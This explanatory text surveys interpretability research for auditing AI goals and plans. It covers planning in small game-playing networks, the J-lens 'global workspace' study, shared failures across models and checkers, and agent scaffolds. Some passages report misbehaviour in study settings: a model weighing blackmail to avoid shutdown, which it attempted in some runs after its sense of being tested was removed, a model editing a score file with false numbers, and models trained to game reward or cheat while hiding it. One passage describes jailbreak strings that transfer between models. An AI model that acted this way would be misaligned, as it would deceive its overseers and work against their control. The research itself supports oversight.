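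The team also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's square to the first's. Setting just one of its connections to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Finally, they used a probe, a small model trained to read particular information from a network's activations. It identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

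Other heads followed the movements of particular pieces. The team identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly across the 15 layers. This fits the prediction in *Searching for Search* that a transformer has to learn similar routines several times. An inspector would have to look for this part of the process in dozens of places.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several plans. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several sequences and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied considerably with the position.

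Correctly reading the sequence of moves the network has planned isn't enough to predict its choice either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something had overridden it. The paper concludes that learned priors (general tendencies acquired in training) override the look-ahead. None of these studies located a separate goal of winning or replaced it with another goal.

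### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed account of planning in a network is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of how its actions change the board. Unlike a transformer, it runs the same layers three times for each move.

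*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that many probes predicted the agent's future behaviour accurately, but most had little effect when researchers used them to edit its activations. The main exception was a probe for the directions the boxes would move. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one.

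In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on 3,000 games to predict, from the agent's activations, how it would next enter each square and which way it would next push a box off that square. On 1,000 other games, these probes did far better than probes that read only the board. A probe that read a single square's activations did almost as well as one that also read the surrounding squares, so the information about a square was where an inspector would expect to find it, in that square's own activations. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, they could see the network begin an attractive route, abandon it because it was blocked, and form a longer one. Editing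 the plans changed what the agent did.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that an inspector could read much of the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represented the paths of the boxes or the agent. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel meant that a box on that square would move right. They found no clear pattern in 21 of the other channels.

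To test these labels, they erased what the channels carried over from one step to the next:

| Channels erased | Fall in the rate of solved puzzles |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second and third rows can be compared fairly because both involve the same number of channels. The researchers also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing its activations. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probe. The figures for the agent's own movements were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also picked up channels that correlated with the plan but did not help produce the behaviour.

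The weights show how the network builds the plan. It starts short paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. Walls create negative values, which can spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The team trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. They also found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

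Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. This is reasonable under the 2019 definition, although the objective is less explicit than it would be in a hand-written program. The search is much less general by Wentworth's definition, because it can handle new arrangements of boxes and targets but only one kind of goal. The targets' positions are easy to find, but the preference for putting boxes on them seems to lie in the weights that start paths at the targets. Editing a path changes the plan for reaching this goal but leaves the goal unchanged.

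The network's preference for short routes is even harder to locate. The agent learned it because training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels contain no such penalty. The network usually chooses the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. An inspector who looked only at the stored values could wrongly conclude that the agent had no preference for short routes. MYCIN's diagnostic strategy was similarly hard to find.

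### Planned rhymes

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a form of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that features (patterns of activity they associated with particular concepts) for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green".

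The researchers had therefore found a planned word, and when they changed it, the rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. This is better evidence of planning than a probe that only predicts the final word. But a rhyme is a subgoal, and the experiment didn't reveal why the model was writing a poem or what other goals it had. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply only to the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights can cover every input.

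| Network | What researchers found | What they changed | Whether they replaced the overall goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | The position of the cheese | The destination, in many cases | In part, by moving the destination |
| Chess | Future moves | The probability of the correct move | No |
| Sokoban | Planned paths | The paths and the resulting actions | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Possible rhymes | The final word and the words leading up to it | No |

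### What it would take to read a goal

A signal can predict behaviour without representing a goal. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that seemed to find "king safety" in AlphaZero, another chess program. Such a probe might instead be detecting something that often accompanies a safe king, such as the number of pieces on the board. Changing a signal can show that it affects behaviour, but not necessarily what it represents.

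The philosopher David Chalmers set a more demanding standard in a 2025 paper on what he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude, such as belief or desire, is a relation to a proposition, which is something that could be true or false. Finding that a network represents cheese identifies a concept. To describe a goal, an inspector must also identify a proposition, such as "the agent reaches the cheese", and show that the network's attitude to it is more like desire than belief. Chalmers doesn't require the system to be conscious or to have attitudes exactly like a person's.

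By this standard, it is uncertain what the maze experiment changed. Editing the activation might have given the network a new destination as its goal, or it might have left the goal alone and given the network a false belief about where the cheese was. The network would go to the same square in either case.

To help tell these two possibilities apart, researchers could train a network to approach the cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red, then make the same edit. If the edit changes a belief about where the cheese is, the network should avoid the chosen square when the light is red. If the edit sets a destination, the network should go to that square whatever the colour. A BDI agent wouldn't need this experiment, because it stores its beliefs and goals separately.

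Chalmers's longer-term aim is thought logging, a running record of all the relevant attitudes in an AI system. A log for the maze network that listed only "reach the cheese" would be accurate in many mazes but badly misleading in the others, because it would omit the network's tendency to head for the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the network, demonstrated that tendency by observing its behaviour in mazes where the cheese was not in that corner, before Mini and colleagues looked at its activations.

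## The transformer as a shared design: which findings and which faults carry over

The studies of maze, chess and Sokoban networks each mapped the inside of one small network or a few close copies. Auditors of language models would need to do the same for many much larger networks. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, so some of what researchers learn about one model might apply to others. Models that share a design could also share faults, including the models that developers use to check others.

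### What all transformers have in common

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which at first records little more than which token it is. Each layer changes the list in two steps:

1. list after attention = list + information from earlier tokens
2. list after feed-forward = list after attention + result of a calculation on that list alone

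The first step moves information between tokens. A layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's list. The feed-forward step multiplies one token's list by learned weights, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second set of weights. After the last layer, another set of weights, the unembedding matrix, turns the latest token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to choose the next token.

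Suppose a transformer is completing the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Attention can bring information about webs to the final word, and later layers can add a representation of a spider and then raise the score of "8". The design doesn't require the model to work this way or to represent "spider" in a particular place.

The transformer is therefore a common architecture but not an explicit one. An inspector can find the residual stream at any layer and token of any transformer, as easily as a debugger finds a memory cell, but the numbers in it have no labels and their order is arbitrary. For example, a model with only two numbers at each position could represent "spider" as (1, 0) and "ant" as (0.8, 0.6). A second model could represent them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which is the same pair turned through 90 degrees. The angle between the two words is the same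 in both models, and with suitably adjusted weights both would give the same answers. But an inspector who had learned from the first model that a high first number means "spider" would misread the second.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that a transformer's weights can compensate for rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the residual stream, but not for stretching it in one direction. This is because transformers normally rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. The angles between concepts are therefore a real property of a model, while the individual coordinates are not.

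Looking at single components doesn't solve the problem either, because one neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, depending on the context (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025, *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*). The location premise therefore fails for goals and reasoning steps at the level of individual numbers and components, though it could still hold for patterns spread across many of them.

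### Tools, methods and findings

Software tools carry over between transformers most easily. A program that records or overwrites the residual stream needs only small changes to work on another model. Methods also carry over, but with more work. Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on a chess network, works on any transformer, but each new model needs its own test inputs, runs and interpretation.

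Specific findings are the hardest to transfer. "This head copies names" is a fact about one set of trained weights, and it helps with another model only if that model has learned something similar. In the earlier estimate of audit work, F + nc, F is the effort of learning the design, and shared tools and methods let auditors do that only once. Only findings that carry over can reduce c, the effort of checking each system's content, and c is most of the work because each model has billions of weights.

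The hope that findings about one transformer will carry over to others rests on universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that performs a step of the computation.

Induction heads are a well-known example of a finding that carries over between transformers. If a text has mentioned "Ada Byron" and the word "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Byron". Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers of many sizes learn such heads. Someone inspecting a new transformer can expect to find some, but has to search for them because their positions vary.

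### Early tests of universality

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the operations of mathematical groups. In one task, the network received two ways of rearranging five items and had to find the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing one after the other. The team concluded that all the networks used one general method, which turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Several sets of matrices work equally well, and networks with different random starting weights chose different sets and learned them in a different order. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and argued that it used a different algorithm. Skilled researchers disagree about how even a network this small works, so legibility is already a problem before anyone tries to apply the finding to other networks.

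Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that responded to the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear meaning. Because so few neurons matched, a neuron-by-neuron map of one copy would have been almost useless for another.

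Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) compared the relations that models learn between concepts, instead of comparing neurons. Their paper named the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on one shared representation of the world. They took about a thousand captioned pictures, found each picture's ten nearest neighbours inside a vision model, and counted how many matched the ten nearest neighbours of its caption inside a language model. Better language models had more matches. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The models had learned some of the same relations, but most neighbours differed.

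### Why a high correlation can mislead

Measures of similarity between models have to ignore rotation, since the individual numbers are arbitrary. To compute one common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), researchers choose a set of words, record in a table how similar each pair is inside each of two models, and compare the two tables. Identical patterns score 1, and unrelated patterns score 0 on average in the version that corrects for small samples.

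A high score shows that two models contain similar information, but not that they use it in the same way. Two networks might both track sentence length, for example, while only one uses it to determine where a line ends and the other doesn't use it at all. The Sokoban probes had the same weakness, because some of the activity they detected matched the plan but did not help produce the behaviour.

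Studies of state-space models show how much the choice of measure matters. Instead of using attention, models such as Mamba compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state, which they update with each token. Several teams have compared these models with transformers using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large list.

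Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features of Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m over 10 million tokens. The comparison used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens both features respond to divided by the number at least one responds to. If one feature responds to 60 tokens and another to 50, with 40 in common, the score is 40/70, or 0.57. Nagaraj found no systematic divergence and reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features fell towards the upper end of the observed scores. That figure describes the distribution of scores, not the size of a typical overlap, and Nagaraj calls the support for universality preliminary. Mamba also seemed to combine unrelated oddities of syntax in single "junk drawer" neurons, while the transformer kept similar cases apart.

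*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared Mamba and transformer circuits and found a similarity of 0.78 for activations but 0.23 for function, with only 5% of features transferable. An auditor who saw only the activation similarity might expect most findings about one design to hold for the other.

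Comparing circuits directly can answer questions that a single score leaves open. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba has a circuit much like the transformer's induction heads, except that it stores information about a token at the next token's position. An inspector who looked for that information where a transformer stores it would not find it. Hybrid models, which combine Mamba layers with attention layers, are more like transformers. While developing its hybrid model Jamba in 2024, AI21 Labs found apparent induction heads in the attention layers of a smaller experimental version.

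A stronger test is to move information from one network to another and check whether the second network's behavior changes as expected. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this by learning reversible linear maps that align part of one network's activity with part of another's. Suppose one network has counted three items and another has counted five. If the aligned activity holds the count, copying it from the first network into the second should make the second behave as if it had counted three. Grant reports successful transfers of such values between networks with different starting weights and different architectures. The test covers one chosen variable at a time, so success with a count doesn't show whether anything else corresponds.

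### A workspace of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, July 2026) looks for readable reasoning inside a transformer. It searches for activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text, and tests whether the model also uses this activity for silent reasoning. The paper draws a comparison with global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which a small store of information is available to many specialised processes. It takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

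Its tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the first would alter the second. If a small push raised the score of "spider" at a rate of 3 in one context and 1 in another, the average would be 2. The team averaged over 1,000 prompts, which reduces effects specific to one context.

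To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own unembedding, which produces a ranked list of words. Each word has a direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of combinations of a few such vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the sentence about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream, changing nothing else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

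When the experiment was repeated on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, exchanging that step for another produced the answer that fitted the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the middle steps worked best in earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly did, which suggests that the model used the middle step before it had calculated the answer. This is evidence against the possible objection that the "ant" vector simply contains some of the answer "6".

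Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activity. The researchers found each middle step's pattern without the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part explained only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the larger outside part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space. This strongly supports the causal premise, because the readable part influenced the answer much more than its size would suggest.

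A model can use the same vector to answer many questions. The team replaced "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present.

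### When the model uses what the lens shows

A word in the readout does not always affect the task in hand. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question:

| Task | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
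| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout for all these tasks, but it influenced only the first three answers. An auditor who saw the word while the model was continuing the passage would correctly identify the language but be wrong about what kept the output in Spanish.

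Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at a consistent width, so it must keep track of the number of characters. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the numbers did not change the line breaks. When it was asked how many characters the line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space matters when a model has to report information or use it flexibly, but that many practised skills bypass it. Removing the strongest J-space content reduced performance on multi-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive. The team cannot yet predict whether an unfamiliar task will depend on the J-space. An auditor therefore has to establish whether the J-space affects the model's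 output on each important task, whereas GPS used the same goal records throughout.

The location and legibility premises are also only partly true. In Sonnet 4.5, the readable content lies between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Before that the readouts are mostly noise, and after it they mainly give the next word. Even in the middle layers, some of the lens's word lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attempt to give a model hidden instructions, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. A list containing "blackmail" and "executive" could reflect a plan to blackmail the executive, a decision not to, or a suspicion that the executive is a blackmailer.

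### What the lens offers an auditor

The blackmail example comes from a real test in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, its readouts included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words about tests. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. An ordinary test would have recorded perfect behaviour without showing how much it depended on the model detecting the test. The altered model still declined in 93% of runs, which limits the concern. A readout alone is also not enough, because "blackmail" had appeared in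 the readout of a model that never attempted it.

In another case, during pre-release checks of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false numbers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, interprets this as a sign of the model's intentions. The word could also have described the action accurately without helping to cause it. The researchers did not report removing "manipulation" to see whether the model would still have edited the file.

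The team also tested the lens on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never showed them for a normal version of the model. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its replies to ordinary programming requests.

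But those words were already common after the second model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any. So the readout may partly reflect a topic the model had learned about rather than a settled intention to cheat. An auditor could use it to decide which model to investigate, but would need further tests to support an accusation.

In another causal check, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when interrupted and asked for them. They tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 ethics-related word directions raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them.

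Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would detect every dangerous plan. A habit practised often enough might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does, and a plan with no single-word name might not show up clearly.

### Does the workspace carry over?

All these experiments used Anthropic's own models, so the finding needed a test on another company's model. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes one in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited from outside experts. His team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights.

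The evidence that the two steps are separate is weaker in Qwen, where exchanging the middle step and exchanging the answer worked about equally well on some questions. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. He also found that ten short prompts are enough to build a useful lens, so making a new one for each model takes little effort.

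Murphy and Brostow tested transfer much more widely. They calculated J-lens vectors for 45 models, including 23 language models from five families, and examined how the relations between 1,456 words matched across models. In late layers, the average CKA score between language models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Scores rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then stopped rising.

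Part of this similarity has little to do with reasoning. The unembedding matrices alone scored 0.64, because words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar output weights. After the researchers removed the effect of standard statistics about which words occur together, the late-layer score was still 0.72.

They then tested whether the vectors had the same effects across models. They fitted a rotation from one model to another on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words. A push towards "dog" should, as a side effect, also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In the middle layers, the side effects of the transferred vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors, compared with 0.85 for the best unrestricted linear map. A rotation can't stretch one model's space to fit another's, so its success is better evidence of shared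 structure than the success of a more flexible map.

In another test, they took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text and used a rotation to map it into Qwen3-VL, a model that also processes images. When they added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photo of a dog, the model answered "elephant". In photos showing two dogs side by side, such changes affected only the chosen half of the photo in 92% of tests.

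This is good evidence for the transfer premise, but it covers a narrow kind of finding, since most of the tests involve common single words. An auditor who knows how "elephant" maps from one model to another still doesn't know whether the second model has a hidden objective or which tasks depend on the mapped direction. Auditors also have less need to transfer J-lens vectors than other findings, because anyone with the weights needed for the rotation can usually calculate the second model's vectors directly. Transferring a finding that is harder to produce, such as a carefully tested sign of deception, would save more work, but these experiments don't establish that this is possible.

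### When everyone uses the same system

Similar models may also fail in similar ways. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same system. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can make everyone worse off even if the system is more accurate than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. To rank candidates, a firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

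Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. For human evaluators, a ranking becomes half as likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The algorithm is slightly better, because each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46 instead of 0.5. It ranks the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a human. The average value of each firm's new employee is then:

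| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, each gets 1.236, which is less than the 1.241 they would get with two human evaluators. When the algorithm underrates a good candidate, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas an independent evaluator might have corrected it. The loss is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. The result shows only that the accuracy of each decision-maker doesn't determine how well they do together.

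Language models can share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made freely available models comply with harmful requests. Many of the same strings worked on commercial models whose weights they could not access. More than 80% of attempts succeeded against GPT-3.5, but only about 2% against Claude 2, so a shared transformer design did not guarantee a shared weakness. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable partly because the Vicuna models they used in the search had trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

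### How much a second checker adds

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

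Such agreement is a particular problem when one model marks another's work, because a judge that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable.

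The cost is easy to calculate for two checkers that each miss a share p of faults. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the correlation ρ is 0 and both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If ρ is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4%. Out of 1,000 faults, one checker misses 100. Adding the second reduces this to 10 if their misses are independent, but only to 64 if ρ is 0.6.

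A less accurate checker can therefore be the better second choice. If it missed 20% of faults independently of the first checker, the pair would miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of faults, less than a third of what they would miss with the more accurate but correlated checker.

The ρ of 0.6 in this example describes how far the checkers' misses fall on the same cases. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is a different quantity, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. To estimate ρ for an audit, someone would need to plant known faults and record which ones each checker misses.

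Auditors who use the same interpretability tool can also miss the same things. If ten auditors rely on the J-lens, they could all miss a plan that has no single-word name, even if each examines a different model. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found their coding errors because they had two independent software packages to compare.

### Shared data or shared design?

It would be useful to know whether models resemble each other because they are transformers or because they learn from much the same text. If the design is responsible, a state-space model might be a good independent checker for a transformer. If the text is responsible, changing the design would help much less. The existing comparisons vary different things:

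| Comparison | What the models share | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-2 | Design and training text | Random starting weights | 1–5% of neurons have counterparts |
| Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, by Nagaraj | Training text | Design and size | No systematic difference in features |
| Language models with untrained layers, by Murphy and Brostow | General design | Family, and trained unembeddings | CKA of 0.57, against 0.78 with trained layers |
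| Language models and image classifiers, by Murphy and Brostow | General design | Data and task | Transferred vectors have 20–23% of the effect of the receiver's own |

The second row is the most direct evidence that similarity doesn't require a shared design, because both models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* found little functional similarity between the two designs, so features that look alike may still have different functions.

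The third row shows that scores can be fairly high even when the layers have learned nothing. The researchers reset the layers of ten models to random values, kept only their trained unembeddings, and still got a score of 0.57. Part of the score therefore comes from the output vocabulary and from connections that carry that vocabulary through the layers unchanged. Only the rise from 0.57 to 0.78 depends on what the layers learned.

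The image classifiers in the last row had never trained on text. Transfer still worked in both directions for all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, so some similarity exists without shared data. The effect was modest, and about two-thirds of it applied equally to closely related categories, such as other kinds of dog. The models also need a similar kind of output, since vision models that had not learned to name or classify things did not align in this way.

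It is less clear whether a shared architecture leads to shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture make more similar mistakes, but such models often come from the same company and so share data, training methods and sometimes starting weights, which could also explain the similarity. Faulty answer keys could also inflate the agreement among accurate models, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as having made the same mistake.

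Starting weights can matter separately from architecture. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. A preference can therefore pass between models with the same base model through data that an auditor would have no reason to object to.

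A cleaner experiment would train transformers and state-space models of equal size on two separate collections of text, with several random starts for each of the four combinations. Researchers could then compare the models' mistakes on questions with verified answers. Data would be the main cause if models trained on the same text made more similar mistakes than models with the same design, and architecture would be if the reverse were true. If mistakes were equally similar across all four combinations, the same questions might simply be hard for any model. The two collections would still describe the same world and repeat many of the same popular errors, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of data.

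Auditors can choose checkers before anyone settles the cause. They can plant faults in a test system, run each pair of candidate checkers on it, and choose the pair that together misses the fewest. The result holds only for the kinds of fault they planted.

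## Language-model agents: common components, written reasoning and logs

Interpretability tools such as the J-lens need access to a model's weights, and their readouts take skill to interpret. Agents built around language models also leave records in ordinary language. A scaffold, the conventional software around the model, gives it memory, tools and a control loop, and can save every prompt, reply and tool result. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor can read these records, but still has to find out whether they explain what the agent did.

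### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A language model keeps no information between calls. Each time the scaffold calls it, the model receives a prompt and returns text, so anything it needs to know about earlier steps has to be in that prompt. Sumers and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe how a scaffold makes up for this. Their framework, CoALA, borrows its main parts from older architectures such as Soar. It has four kinds of memory:

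- **Working memory** holds the current situation, as it does in Soar. The scaffold builds each prompt from part of it.
- **Episodic memory** holds records of earlier experiences.
- **Semantic memory** holds facts about the world and the agent.
- **Procedural memory** holds the agent's skills, partly as program code and partly in the model's weights.

The agent can act on its own memory in three ways. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to produce new content for working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Other actions, such as sending a message or moving a robot's arm, affect the outside world.

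In each decision cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, selects one and carries it out. The result goes into working memory and the cycle starts again. Code runs the cycle, but the model usually proposes the actions and often evaluates them.

Sumers and colleagues note that code is easy to interpret but copes badly with situations its designer didn't expect, while a language model is flexible but opaque. They recommend using code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for the model's weaknesses. This is sensible advice for building a capable agent, but following it leaves more of each decision in the model's weights, where an auditor can't read it.

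### One request through the loop

One of their examples is a shopping assistant with a catalogue in semantic memory and each customer's past purchases in episodic memory. It can add to the purchase records but can't change the catalogue or its own code. Suppose a customer asks for shoes like last year's, but waterproof and under £90. One possible run would leave these records:

| Step | Carried out by | Record |
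|---|---|---|
| Store the request and build a prompt | Code | The request and the full prompt |
| Suggest looking up last year's shoes | Model | The suggestion and any written reasoning |
| Search the customer's purchases | Code | The query and the shoes it found |
| Write a catalogue search and run it | Model, then code | The search terms and eight products |
| Score the products and choose the best three | Model, then code | Eight scores and any written reasons |
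| Send the recommendations | Code | The message |
| Summarise the conversation and save a note | Model, then code | "Prefers waterproof shoes" |

These records help an auditor trace mistakes. If the assistant recommends a £95 pair of shoes, the auditor can check whether the catalogue had the wrong price, the search left out the price limit, or the model gave the pair a high score even though its input included the correct price and the limit. In the last case, the records show where the mistake occurred but may not show why the model made it.

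The saved note could mislead the agent later if, for example, the customer wanted waterproof shoes for only one trip. An auditor investigating an odd recommendation six months later needs to know which conversation the note came from. Sumers and colleagues consider it much riskier to let an agent rewrite its own procedures than to let it save notes, because rewriting procedures can easily introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

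The records a scaffold should save also depend on where the agent gets its information. Sumers and colleagues treat the live Wikipedia site as part of the environment because other people can change it. If only the agent can edit an offline copy, they treat that copy as memory. When an agent uses the live site, its log should include the text it read and not only a link, because the page may change before the audit.

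### Agents with the same components leave different records

CoALA can describe very different agents. The first two columns below summarise examples from Sumers and colleagues, and the third follows from how each agent works.

| Agent | How it chooses an action | What an auditor could read |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, a kitchen robot | Scores each of 551 fixed skills | The scores, but no written reasoning |
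| ReAct, an agent for websites and text games | Writes some reasoning, then proposes one action | The reasoning, but no scored alternatives |
| Tree of Thoughts, a puzzle solver | Proposes and evaluates several partial solutions | The alternatives and their evaluations |
| Voyager, a Minecraft player | Writes a program, runs it and saves it if it works | The programs and the feedback on them |

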